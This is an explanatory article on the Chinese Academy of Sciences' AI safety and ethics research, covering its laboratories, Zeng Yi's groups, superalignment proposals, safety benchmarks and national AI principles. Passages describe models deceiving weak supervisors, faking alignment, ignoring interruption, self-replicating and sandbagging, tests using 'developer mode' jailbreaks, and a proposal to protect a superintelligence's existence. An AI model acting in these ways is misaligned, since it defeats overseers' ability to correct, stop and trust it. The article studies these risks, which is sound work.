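# The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its AI safety and ethics research

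## The Academy, its academicians and its AI safety laboratories

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS, 中国科学院) is China's national academy for the natural sciences and technology. The government founded it in November 1949, a month after the People's Republic, and it still reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. The national academies of Britain and the United States mostly honour distinguished scientists and publish advice. CAS does both, but it is also one of the largest research employers in the world, with more than a hundred institutes and its own universities, including the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. It advises the country's leaders, and in 2015 the government named it one of the first official "high-end think tanks". Its roughly 900 academicians (院士, *yuanshi*) form an honorary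 society. They normally hold the title for life and elect new members every two years. Several CAS institutes now study AI ethics and AI safety, meaning how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

Most CAS employees are not academicians, and academicians may work elsewhere. The two groups are easy to confuse because "of the Chinese Academy of Sciences" can describe either. The distinction matters when working out the Academy's position on AI. An employee's research is at least the work of a CAS institute, while an academician at a university holds the Academy's honour and can vote in its elections but may have nothing to do with its laboratories.

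Andrew Yao (姚期智) is the academician who appears most often in AI safety documents. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. When he called for ethical limits on AI in July 2026, the headline of Sina's *83岁中科院院士姚期智喊话AI治理* (2026) opened with his age and his CAS title. But he works outside CAS, and two major AI safety documents list him without mentioning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by international experts of the evidence on AI risks, lists him as a senior adviser from Tsinghua University. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) lists him on its steering committee under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which he heads.

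Zeng Yi (曾毅), the best-known Chinese researcher on AI ethics, worked for CAS for years but does not seem to be an academician. *Berggruen Institute Announces 2018-2019 Class of Fellows in U.S. and China*, a fellowship announcement in Warp, Weft, and Way, lists him as deputy director of a CAS research centre for brain-inspired intelligence. Chinese sources usually call him a "researcher" (研究员), which sounds junior in English but is the top research grade, equal to a full professor. The biography in Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists about a dozen posts and committee seats and a place on a *Time* magazine list, but not the title of academician, which Chinese institutions seldom leave out for somebody who has it.

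The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS, 中国社会科学院) is a different body altogether. The Chinese names differ by two characters, the word for "social", and the English abbreviations by one letter. CASS covers philosophy, law, economics and the rest of the humanities and social sciences, and it has been separate from CAS since 1977. It has its own university and its own honorary title. When Zhao (2026), in *聪明的AI，会像司马光一样“砸缸”吗？*, reported on a public dialogue between Zeng and the archaeologist Feng Shi, Feng's title was *xuebu weiyuan* (学部委员), a member of the CASS academic divisions. (CAS academicians bore that same title until 1993, which does not help.)

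CASS works on AI ethics as well, so the subject matter is no guide to which academy is meant. On 8 November 2026 it held a seminar in Beijing on academic ethics in the age of AI, according to Economic Daily's *“人工智能时代的学术伦理”研讨会举办* (2026). The two academies' universities even turn up in the same document. The contributors to World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) include a scholar from the CASS university among the outside experts and a team from the CAS university in the writing group. (The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation, best known for its yearly summit in Wuzhen.)

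### One word for safety and security

Which CAS laboratories count as safety laboratories depends partly on how one translates *anquan* (安全), the everyday Chinese word for both "safety" and "security". The word refers to preventing industrial accidents when it comes before "production", and to cybersecurity when it comes after "network". Applied to AI, it can cover a robot that injures someone, a cyberattack on a model, a chatbot that produces banned content, and an advanced system that escapes human control.

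Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory at the CAS university in Hefei, illustrated this range at a forum in July 2026. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* that Chen sorted the risks of AI into four kinds, three of which have *anquan* in their names. Production *anquan* concerned unreliable systems at work and unclear responsibility when they fail. Public *anquan* concerned disasters such as the breakdown of intelligent infrastructure. Livelihood *anquan* concerned the further social division that AI might cause. An English translator would probably use "safety" for production and "security" for livelihood, which would hide a link that is plain in Chinese.

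*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of how the United States, the European Union and China turn AI into a security matter, counts 196 uses of *anquan*, which it translates simply as "safety", in its Chinese policy texts. The Chinese phrase for "artificial intelligence" appears 371 times, but *anquan* scores higher on one measure of how central a term is to the network of terms around it. Because the word is so common, its presence in the name of a laboratory or law is weak evidence, on its own, of work on loss of control, and one has to look at the research to find out.

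### The Institute of Computing Technology and its neighbours

The CAS Key Laboratory of AI Safety belongs to the Institute of Computing Technology, the Academy's computer science institute in Beijing. Its members also write the laboratory's name in English as "AI Security". Their research includes work on the trustworthiness of large language models. "Key laboratory" is a status that comes with official recognition and support. The Academy grants it to this laboratory, but a city or ministry may grant it to others.

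Two other Beijing institutes have groups that do work relevant to AI safety. The Institute of Software has a long-established laboratory for Chinese language processing, whose staff moved on to studying language models and how to align them, or make them act as people intend. The Institute of Information Engineering specializes in cybersecurity, and its groups treat AI models like any other system that someone will attack.

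CAS also builds AI, and its staff have founded companies that make the hardware. The Institute of Automation, another Beijing institute, released the first of its Zidong Taichu (紫东太初) models in 2021. They handle images, text and speech together, and the Institute developed them on Huawei's Ascend chips. People from the Institute of Computing Technology started Lenovo in 1984 and later the server maker Sugon, the processor designer Loongson and the AI chip designer Cambricon. The United States added Sugon to its Entity List in 2019, Cambricon and the Institute of Computing Technology in December 2022, and Loongson in 2023. Suppliers need a licence to sell listed organisations goods covered by American export rules. Separate rules, in force since October 2022, restrict sales of the most powerful American AI chips to any buyer in China. These restrictions presumably push researchers at the Institute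 of Computing Technology, which has a safety laboratory, toward Chinese chips and toward models small enough for the hardware they can get, though safety testing needs far less computing power than training a frontier model.

### The Institute of Automation and the groups around Zeng Yi

Most of what foreigners know as CAS work on AI ethics and safety comes from the Institute of Automation (CASIA). An author biography in *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) lists Bo Xu as its director, though such biographies can be out of date. Zeng built up two units at the institute. According to his BrainCog Lab page, he directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab (BrainCog), which tries to build AI modelled on the brain, and is the founding director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

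Zeng's view of how a machine could come to behave well connects the ethics centre with the brain-modelling group. He told Zhao that his team does not train its AI on data but lets it gather experience in an environment, so that it learns to put itself in another's place and develops something like moral intuition. If this is the route to safe AI, it makes sense to study brain science and ethics together.

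The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is small and relies on the Institute of Automation for staff. Its team page lists seven research fellows, all with posts at the Institute, and doctoral students from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Five collaborating fellows work outside China. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, co-leads the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme with Zeng.

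A third unit, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, belongs only partly to the Academy. The city gave it key laboratory status, and the Institute of Automation leads it with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human values and intentions. The laboratory first appeared publicly on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, where the city presented it and six other key laboratories as a network for AI safety and governance. According to Beijing Normal University, the laboratory has over 50 researchers, from fields that include cognitive psychology, brain science and systems science as well as AI. They aim to combine supervision of a system from outside with mechanisms inside it that make it behave well.

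Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) confirms that Zeng was the founding director. The deputy director is Liu Chao, a professor of psychology, and Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* names three more core researchers from that university. Much of the work in a paper from this laboratory may therefore come from people CAS does not employ.

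Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), whose Chinese name also contains the word for "forward-looking", and the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI. Both are formally separate from CAS, but they share so many people with its units that it is hard to attribute a given paper to one organisation.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing how safely models behave. Of its 21 authors, 20 list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, 18 list BrainCog Lab at the Institute of Automation, and 17 list both. Twenty list the Beijing Key Laboratory, and seven list Long-term AI. Zeng is the only one who lists all of these and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The benchmark could defensibly be called a product of either CAS or Beijing-AISI, since most of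 its authors are affiliated with both. The author list does not show who paid for the work or who could have stopped it.

The World Internet Conference's reports make the institutions even harder to tell apart. In November 2025 the conference listed five writers, including Zeng, jointly under Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and the Beijing Key Laboratory, without indicating each writer's affiliation.

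### Zeng Yi's move to Renmin University

Zeng's main affiliation changed in 2026. When he lectured at Yenching Academy, a college of Peking University, on 5 November 2025, his hosts introduced him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation and dean of Beijing-AISI. The *People's Daily* still listed him in both posts on 9 January 2026, in his conversation about superintelligence with one of the newspaper's commentators (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). The benchmark paper by Tong and colleagues listed him at the Institute in February.

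By 4 July 2026 Zeng Yi had become Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence of Renmin University of China, a large state university in Beijing. Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) gave him this title in its report of his speech on the risk of human extinction. He was still dean of Beijing-AISI. Guangming's *曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026) also used the Renmin title in its coverage of the Wuzhen summit in November.

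The change therefore became public between February and early July 2026, though that period could have begun in January, because papers often carry the affiliation their authors had when they did the work. None of these notices gives the date of the move or says whether Zeng keeps a post at CAS, perhaps part-time. In August 2026, an undated team page of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance still listed him as director, at the Institute of Automation, but institutes are slow to update such pages. The contributor list in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is better evidence. It lists him at Renmin University and Beijing-AISI, with no mention of CAS, whereas the previous year's report had him at CAS and Beijing-AISI. It seems more likely than not that he has left the Academy's staff.

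It is also unclear who now runs the CAS units. None of these sources names a successor at BrainCog Lab, the ethics centre or the Beijing Key Laboratory. The gap is awkward for the key laboratory because the Institute of Automation is supposed to lead it, yet the laboratory's founding director now appears in public as a professor elsewhere.

Some of the people seem to have moved with Zeng, at least as the reports list them. Lu Enmeng and Wang Zhengqi wrote the 2025 report with him under a heading that included the Institute of Automation. In the 2026 report, they are in the writing group under Renmin University and Beijing-AISI, and the heading no longer includes the Institute or the Beijing Key Laboratory. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences still supplied four of the 2026 writers, three of whom had worked on the previous report.

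## Technical research on aligning and testing AI models

The groups Zeng built up at the Institute of Automation produced the most ambitious CAS proposal for superalignment, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; earlier version titled *Redefining Superalignment*). Developers mostly align language models by having people rate answers and then training the model to give the kind that people rate highly. The paper starts from the problem that this stops working once people can no longer judge the answers. In 2023 OpenAI researchers tried a workaround in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, and GPT-4 still recovered much of its ability. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this would work with more capable models. A strong model might learn to deceive its weak supervisor, and a real superintelligence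 might see no reason to keep learning from one.

Their alternative has two parts. The first is external oversight, in which automated tools look for situations where the system's values differ from human ones and trace the cause, so that people can correct the training signal in the right place. People keep the final decision, and they must be able to follow how the tools reach their conclusions, because the system could be faking good behaviour. The standards would also change as human values change.

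The second half of the proposal is "intrinsic" alignment. The system would first acquire a sense of self, which would let it distinguish itself from others. It would then learn to take another's perspective and to treat what happens to others as if it were happening to itself. Moral intuition is supposed to grow out of this, followed later by moral reasoning. The approach is modeled on biology and draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account, in which morality in mammals began with care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and groups. The researchers would start this process now, while AI is still controllable, much as one teaches a child.

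"Co-alignment" would require people to change as well as AI. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to ask for rights, and their draft principles for such systems include protecting the systems' existence. This is hard to reconcile with giving humans the final decision, since they may need to switch the system off. The proposal also includes no experiment, so the evidence has to come from other work in the programme.

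### An agent that smashes vats

Sima Guang, an eleventh-century historian and statesman, is said to have broken a large water vat as a boy to save a child who had fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) based a small simulated world on this story in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. An agent moves around a grid and can smash any vats next to it. It gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step, but there is no reward for rescuing a trapped person or leaving a vat intact. If the agent walks into a vat, it is stuck until the episode ends, which gives it some experience of the trapped person's position.

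In work by Tong and colleagues, an agent generates imaginary tasks with random rewards alongside its real task, and learns from its own experience how valuable each situation would be in those tasks. The researchers use these estimates to add two terms to the agent's reward. The first penalizes side effects, such as breaking a vat. The second applies the estimates to a trapped person, which gives the agent an incentive to help.

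Four of the six layouts contained a trapped person. By the end of training, agents with both terms rescued that person in 99.5% to 99.8% of episodes. Agents with neither term did so in 0% to 3.5% of episodes in three of the layouts, but in 98.7% in the fourth, where the vat holding the person stood on the shortest route and the agents smashed it to get past. Someone who saw only that layout could mistake their behavior for kindness.

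The penalty for side effects protected the vats when nobody needed rescuing. In the simplest layout, 99.2% of vats survived with both the penalty and the empathy term, compared with 0.7% with the empathy term alone. The penalty was much less effective when there was a person to save. In a layout that tested whether the agent would take a detour to avoid breaking an extra vat, 51.9% of vats survived with both terms and 56.1% with the empathy term alone.

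This is weak evidence about large models. The researchers wrote the empathy term themselves, though they call the altruism "autonomous", and an agent rewarded for helping somebody will tend to help. The trapped person never moves and has one obvious need, which the agent can learn about by climbing into a vat. A language model deals with people who want different things, and it has no comparable way to learn what they need.

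There is some evidence that a related idea works in language models. Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), who are not a CAS group, trained models to represent themselves and others more similarly internally. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of deceptive answers in their test scenario fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) includes the objection that this method rests mostly on intuition. The method also depends on correctly identifying which network activity represents "self" and "other", which is itself hard.

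Zeng and colleagues note that an AI able to model other minds might use that ability to deceive people and escape oversight, and they cite evidence that language models can already induce false beliefs in other agents. In the vat world, if someone reversed the sign of the empathy term, the same estimates would reward the agent for leaving people trapped. An AI's understanding of others probably improves with its general ability, but concern for them has to be built in and checked. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep external oversight as a safeguard. However, that oversight would have to catch a deceptive AI smarter than its supervisors, the problem that led them to pursue intrinsic alignment.

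### What ForesightSafety Bench measures

Haibo Tong is the first author of both the vat study and ForesightSafety Bench, the February 2026 benchmark that CAS shares with Beijing-AISI. Two Beijing city bodies and the Institute of Automation supported the benchmark, according to its acknowledgements. ForesightSafety Bench divides AI risk into 94 categories on three levels. The "fundamental" level covers harmful content, such as hate speech and privacy violations, and agents that cheat or ignore instructions to stop. The "extended" level covers robots, science, social behaviour, the environment and catastrophic risks. The "industrial" level covers eight sectors, including finance and healthcare.

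The researchers tested 22 models, though not every model took every test. They say the benchmark has "tens of thousands" of data points, which includes results as well as questions. The robot tests have 3,403 scenarios, but the newly written social tests have only 140 cases across seven categories. If the cases are evenly divided, each category has 20, so a single answer can change a category's score by five percentage points.

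For most categories, another AI model, GPT-4o, judges whether each answer breaks that category's rules. The score is the percentage of answers that do, so lower is better. For hidden behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming, the researchers compare a model's answers in a neutral setting with its answers under pressure or temptation. They also repeat many tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

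| Model | Harmful content, asked directly | Harmful content, with jailbreaks | Ignoring interruption | Dangerous robot commands | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 69.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.7 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 33.0 | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 33.1 | 82.0 | 12.7 | 63.2 |

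When asked directly, all but one of the models tested produced harmful content less than 5% of the time. Scores were much worse and varied far more in the newer categories. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on catastrophic risks and worst of all 22 models on robot commands, such as pouring water over a cleaning robot. GPT-5.2 did best on robot commands, at 9.0%, but failed every test of whether it would stop when interrupted. A good record on harmful text therefore seems to predict little about the other categories, which is probably the most useful finding.

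Tong and colleagues also argue that stronger reasoning can make a model less safe. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, did worse than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 on most measures. But this is only one pair of models, and the developer may have given Speciale less safety training. Speciale also did almost 20 points better on catastrophic risks. Gemini 3 Flash was safer under jailbreaks than its less capable predecessor, giving harmful content 1.7% of the time compared with 33.1%.

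Several of the scores do not measure what their labels suggest. In the manipulation test, the researchers instruct the model to be manipulative and see whether it resists. This is a fair test of whether the model obeys a bad instruction, but it does not measure whether the model would manipulate people unprompted. The researchers also ask for a bluff in the bluffing test, and in the test for feints they count a clever decoy plan as the risky behaviour. Most models scored 90% or more on feints. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models turn to deception spontaneously, but it could equally show that the models are good at strategy games.

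The "absent supervisors" category is even odder, because it uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that involve no supervisor to evade. Almost every model has a violation rate above 74%, but a wrong answer to a chemistry question isn't evidence that a model is slipping out of control. The rates look strange even as a count of mistakes, since Gemini 3 Pro has a violation rate of 95.1% and Google reported that it answers about 92% of the hardest GPQA questions correctly.

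Then there is the question of whether refusing a prompt amounts to behaving safely. The tests for catastrophic risks are written scenarios with written answers. GPT-4o's score of 100% for self-replication means that the judge found all its answers unsafe. It did not copy itself anywhere. The reverse error matters more: a model can refuse in a questionnaire and still do the wrong thing when it has real tools and a long task. A model that refused everything would also look excellent on most of these tests while being useless. (GPT-4o, incidentally, served as the judge in the tests for catastrophic risks as well as taking them.)

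The jailbreak tests are also weak evidence of how well models resist new attacks, because they use old, well-known ones. All five jailbreaks come from a public collection, and two of them tell the model to pretend to be in "developer mode". On science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers 24.8% of the time when asked directly and 1.6% of the time with jailbreaks, presumably because it recognised them.

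### Content safety and its distance from loss of control

Much other CAS work treats safety as a matter of what a model outputs. The introduction to a 2024 special issue of the *Journal of Computer Research and Development*, which the Institute of Computing Technology publishes with the China Computer Federation, describes the safety risks of large models mainly as harmful or false output. It mentions extinction risk and superalignment, but the research it introduces is more practical. For one paper in the issue, Lin Meng and colleagues at the Institute of Information Engineering trained a model to judge whether a meme is offensive and explain why.

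The CAS Key Laboratory of AI Safety, at the Institute of Computing Technology, has studied whether developers can correct a model's false output after training. Model editing changes a small part of a network to correct a single fact, which takes far less computation than retraining. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues repeated the tests under conditions closer to ordinary use, with questions from popular question-answering datasets, and the rate fell to 38.5%.

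They traced most of the gap to a shortcut in the earlier tests. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. The earlier testers fed the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, so a mistake could not affect what came after it. They also stopped the model at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that would have followed. Real users can do neither, since they do not know the answer. The editing methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row, a number that a company keeping its model up to date would soon reach. This work is narrower than ForesightSafety Bench, but its result is firmer because there is little dispute about whether a model's answer is right.

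*M3-SafetyBench* shows most clearly how content safety differs from loss of control. Weiping Yang, Haojie Cheng and colleagues built this Chinese-language benchmark of more than 170,000 items and tested 19 models on it. The two first authors are at Beijing Jiaotong University, and several co-authors are at the Institute of Automation, in a different laboratory from Zeng's. Some items are multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law, and the organisation and history of the Communist Party. Others are open questions whose answers must meet a standard, such as upholding national unity and social stability under "ideology". A further set contains sensitive prompts that the model should refuse.

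The overall score is out of 100, and higher is better. Political safety has a weight of 0.5, personal safety 0.3 and general safety 0.2. Scores ranged from 69.63 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96.76 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k. A second part of the benchmark, "functional safety", covers ordinary software weaknesses such as unencrypted data. Neither part has a category for systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves.

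Larger models mostly did better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score rose from 69.63 at 0.5 billion parameters to 95.94 at 14 billion. This is expected, because the test counts ignorance as a safety failure, and larger models get more facts right and follow rules more reliably. But greater capability could increase the risk of loss of control, because a more capable system has more ways to evade its supervisors. A model could score 97 on M3-SafetyBench and still keep running after being ordered to stop. Both benchmarks are about *anquan*, and the Institute of Automation contributed to both, but a good result on one is no reason to expect a good result on the other.

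### Proofs about neural networks

A benchmark covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Researchers at the Institute of Software work on verification, which aims to prove that a network behaves in a certain way on every input within a given range. This is difficult even for a tiny network. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each copy *x*, and the output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 0.

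Plain interval arithmetic records only that each neuron lies between 0.4 and 0.6, not that the two always have the same value. It therefore calculates the lowest possible difference as 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the highest as 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This range contains the true answer but is too wide. If the safety rule was that the output must stay below 0.1, the method could not confirm it, although the rule holds. In a network with many layers, such errors accumulate until the ranges are useless.

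The remedy is to track each neuron's value as an expression in *x*. Both neurons equal *x*, so the output is exactly *x* − *x* = 0. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Jianlin Li, Jiangchao Liu and colleagues, 2019) combines this kind of tracking with older methods for analysing programs to get tighter ranges and faster proofs.

Real networks are harder to verify because their neurons do more than copy their inputs. A common type passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. If its input could be positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output. The verifier can split the problem into two cases, but 30 such neurons may produce over a billion combinations. It can instead enclose the output between straight lines, which is quick but loses precision again.

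Such proofs therefore work best for small or medium-sized networks and simple properties. A typical proof shows that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter the label a classifier gives it. Others cover small control networks, such as experimental ones for avoiding collisions between aircraft. For larger image classifiers, Renjue Li, Pengfei Yang and colleagues (2022) at the Institute of Software developed DeepPAC, which samples a network's behaviour to give a guarantee that is weaker than a proof because it holds only with high probability.

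Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will never deceive its users. The obstacles are the model's size and the need for an exact statement of what to prove, since "deceive" does not describe a range of numbers. Verification could still cover a small component around a language model, such as a controller that limits how fast a robot moves. Tong and colleagues recommend a similar approach for robots, in which fixed safety rules can override the model's plan.

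### How CAS compares with other Chinese groups

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies, so it does not include CAS. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, covers research groups in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, and found in the 2025 edition that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year.

CAS's standing in AI safety research could depend more on how papers are counted than on the research itself. If every paper with a CAS author counts, CAS gets credit for ForesightSafety Bench, M3-SafetyBench and the work on editing and verification, and it should do well simply because it employs so many people. If only the first author's first affiliation counts, ForesightSafety Bench goes to Beijing-AISI and M3-SafetyBench to Beijing Jiaotong University. A count limited to frontier risks might also exclude model editing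 and verification, leaving mostly the groups around Zeng to represent CAS.

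## Ethics principles and advice to the Chinese government

CAS helped produce the best-known Chinese statement of AI ethics, the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng Yi led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led the release on 25 May 2019, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The science ministry and the Beijing city government back BAAI, as Packt Hub noted at the time, and despite its name it is not part of CAS. CAS's institutes of Automation and Computing Technology endorsed the principles, as did Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry alliance. The alliance included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

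Seven of the 15 principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Developers should respect privacy, dignity and freedom, reduce bias, and make their systems easier to trace and audit. Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended, and the people it affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data. Governments and others who govern AI should be cautious about applications that could eliminate many jobs, adapt their rules as the technology changes, and cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race". The principles are voluntary, and the text includes no penalties or means of checking compliance.

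The last principle encourages continuous research on the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It also recommends "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future, but gives no details.

On 17 June 2019, 23 days later, a national expert committee under the science ministry published eight governance principles for the whole country. The table compares the two texts, using DigiChina's English *Translation* (2019) for the national one.

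| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | National principles |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolies | Open platforms, to "avoid data/platform monopolies" | "avoid data and platform monopolies" |
| Personal data | "data and service revocation mechanisms" | "personal data authorization and revocation mechanisms" |
| Future systems | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |
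| Other countries | Cooperation to avoid a race | Cooperation that respects each country's own approach |
| Jobs | Caution about uses with huge effects on employment | No mention of employment |
| Security | Safety of data, the system and its surroundings | The same concerns, plus "societal security" |

The two texts are closely alike, and Zeng could have influenced the national document through his seat on the national committee. But 23 days is a short time in which to write a national document, so the two groups were probably drafting in parallel. Either group could have taken phrases from the other, or both could have used a common source. Both texts include "community of common destiny", but this is a slogan of Xi Jinping's, so its appearance in both is not evidence of influence. Showing influence would require dated drafts or an account from a committee member.

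BAAI and its partners, including CAS, followed in September 2020 with principles on AI for children, which put the child's interests first and require guardians' consent. The science ministry's ethics guidelines for robot research, issued on 30 November 2026, reflect similar concerns. Developers of robots for children should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Such concerns were common worldwide by then, so the similarity does not show that the 2020 principles influenced the guidelines.

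### Comparing principles and scoring countries

Before the Beijing principles came out, Zeng had studied what existing AI principles omitted. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 documents from companies, governments, universities and non-profits. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, fairness, safety and AGI, then used software that measures how close words are in meaning to suggest related words. They cut off each list of suggestions at the first word that obviously didn't belong. A document counted as covering a topic if it contained any of the topic's words.

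Only one document covered all ten topics. Companies wrote more about collaboration than others did and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote less about accountability. Most of the documents did not discuss AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues recommended that future ones do so, and the Beijing principles did five months later.

Counting words is a crude way to compare ideas. The researchers note that "race" can refer to an arms race or to discrimination. Word counts can also miss similarities between texts. The clauses on future systems in the two 2019 texts recommend almost the same thing, but the Beijing text would get credit for covering AGI and the national one probably would not. The method did not favor the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, apparently the only Chinese entry in the sample, which the Institute of Automation hosted on its website.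 They came joint seventh for topics and 16th for keywords.

The AGILE Index deserves more scrutiny because it scores countries. The latest edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), rated 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions under four pillars.

| Pillar | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Development | Research activity; infrastructure; industry |
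| Environment | Exposure to AI risk; general readiness to govern |
| Instruments | Strategy; governing bodies; principles; impact assessment; standards; legislation; international participation |
| Effectiveness | Public understanding; public acceptance; inclusiveness; openness of data and models; governance research |

Some indicators are yes-or-no questions worth 100 points or none. For others, the researchers calculate a country's score as 25 × (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + 50, where *x* is the country's figure and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation across all countries. An average country gets 50, a country one standard deviation above the average gets 75, and scores can't go above 100 or below 0. The researchers then average indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and pillars into the total, so each of the four pillars counts for a quarter of the total.

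China ranked first in the 2025 index and the United States second. In the 2024 edition, which covered 14 countries, the United States led with slightly over 70 and China scored 68.5. China Daily presented the 2024 result as a sign of national strength in an article that Asia News Network carried as *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024). Zeng and colleagues attribute the change in order mainly to the American government's repeal of its 2023 executive order on AI, which lowered its legislation score.

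This explanation does not fit their own rules very well. A country still drafting a comprehensive AI law gets 50 points on the relevant indicator, and they describe both countries as drafting one, which would give them equal scores. The appendix even uses the United States as an example of a country that earns the full 100.

The index has an obvious conflict of interest. A national science programme and the Beijing city government funded it. Zeng also sits on the committee that wrote China's national AI principles, and countries earn points for having such principles, so he was partly assessing his own work. But the same group had ranked the United States first a year earlier. Another Chinese index, published by Fudan University in July 2026, also ranks the United States first, with 77.5 points to China's 71.4.

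The choice of indicators is probably a bigger problem than national loyalty. A quarter of the score rewards having a large AI sector, although the index is meant to reflect the idea that governance should keep up with development. That idea implies that countries with larger sectors should have to meet a higher standard. The measure of risk relies on databases of reported incidents, which favours countries where journalists report fewer of them. The index counts public trust in AI as effective governance, but people may trust a technology because they hear little criticism of it.

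The AGILE ranking also has no indicator that directly measures harmful uses of AI by the state. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which covers 135 countries, counts documented cases, though it acknowledges that a country with serious violations may still score well in other areas. The AGILE ranking is better evidence of how many policies and institutions a country has than of how well they protect people.

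### The channels of advice

Most of the Academy's advice to the government never becomes public, and Chinese regulations rarely credit whoever suggested a clause. Advice given in public lectures is easier to trace. In October 2018 Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛), a specialist in computer vision, addressed the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tan is a CAS academician and a former director of the Institute of Automation, but by then he worked for the central government's liaison office in Hong Kong. He told the legislators that AI was good at single tasks but that work on general AI had barely begun. He warned against hype and wanted more basic research, less dependence on foreign technology, and suitable laws.

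China still has no general AI law. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Reducing dependence on foreign chips was already a priority before Tan spoke, and American export controls probably did more to advance it than Tan's lecture did.

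The Party's top leadership has also sought advice on AI from outside CAS. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who belongs to the separate Chinese Academy of Engineering. The same issue covered a model AI law drafted by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, not by the government.

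The expert committee's language is the easiest to trace in later government documents. In September 2021 the committee followed its principles with a set of ethical norms, under which people may stop an AI system at any time and AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese phrase for that last requirement appears word for word in an official AI safety framework of September 2026, and Xi had used much the same words in July. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that ethics reviews must now focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, which are also three of the norms' headings. These matches are good evidence that officials reused the committee's language, but they do not show that Zeng or anyone else from CAS wrote it, since the chair, Xue Lan, is at Tsinghua University and the members come from many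 institutions.

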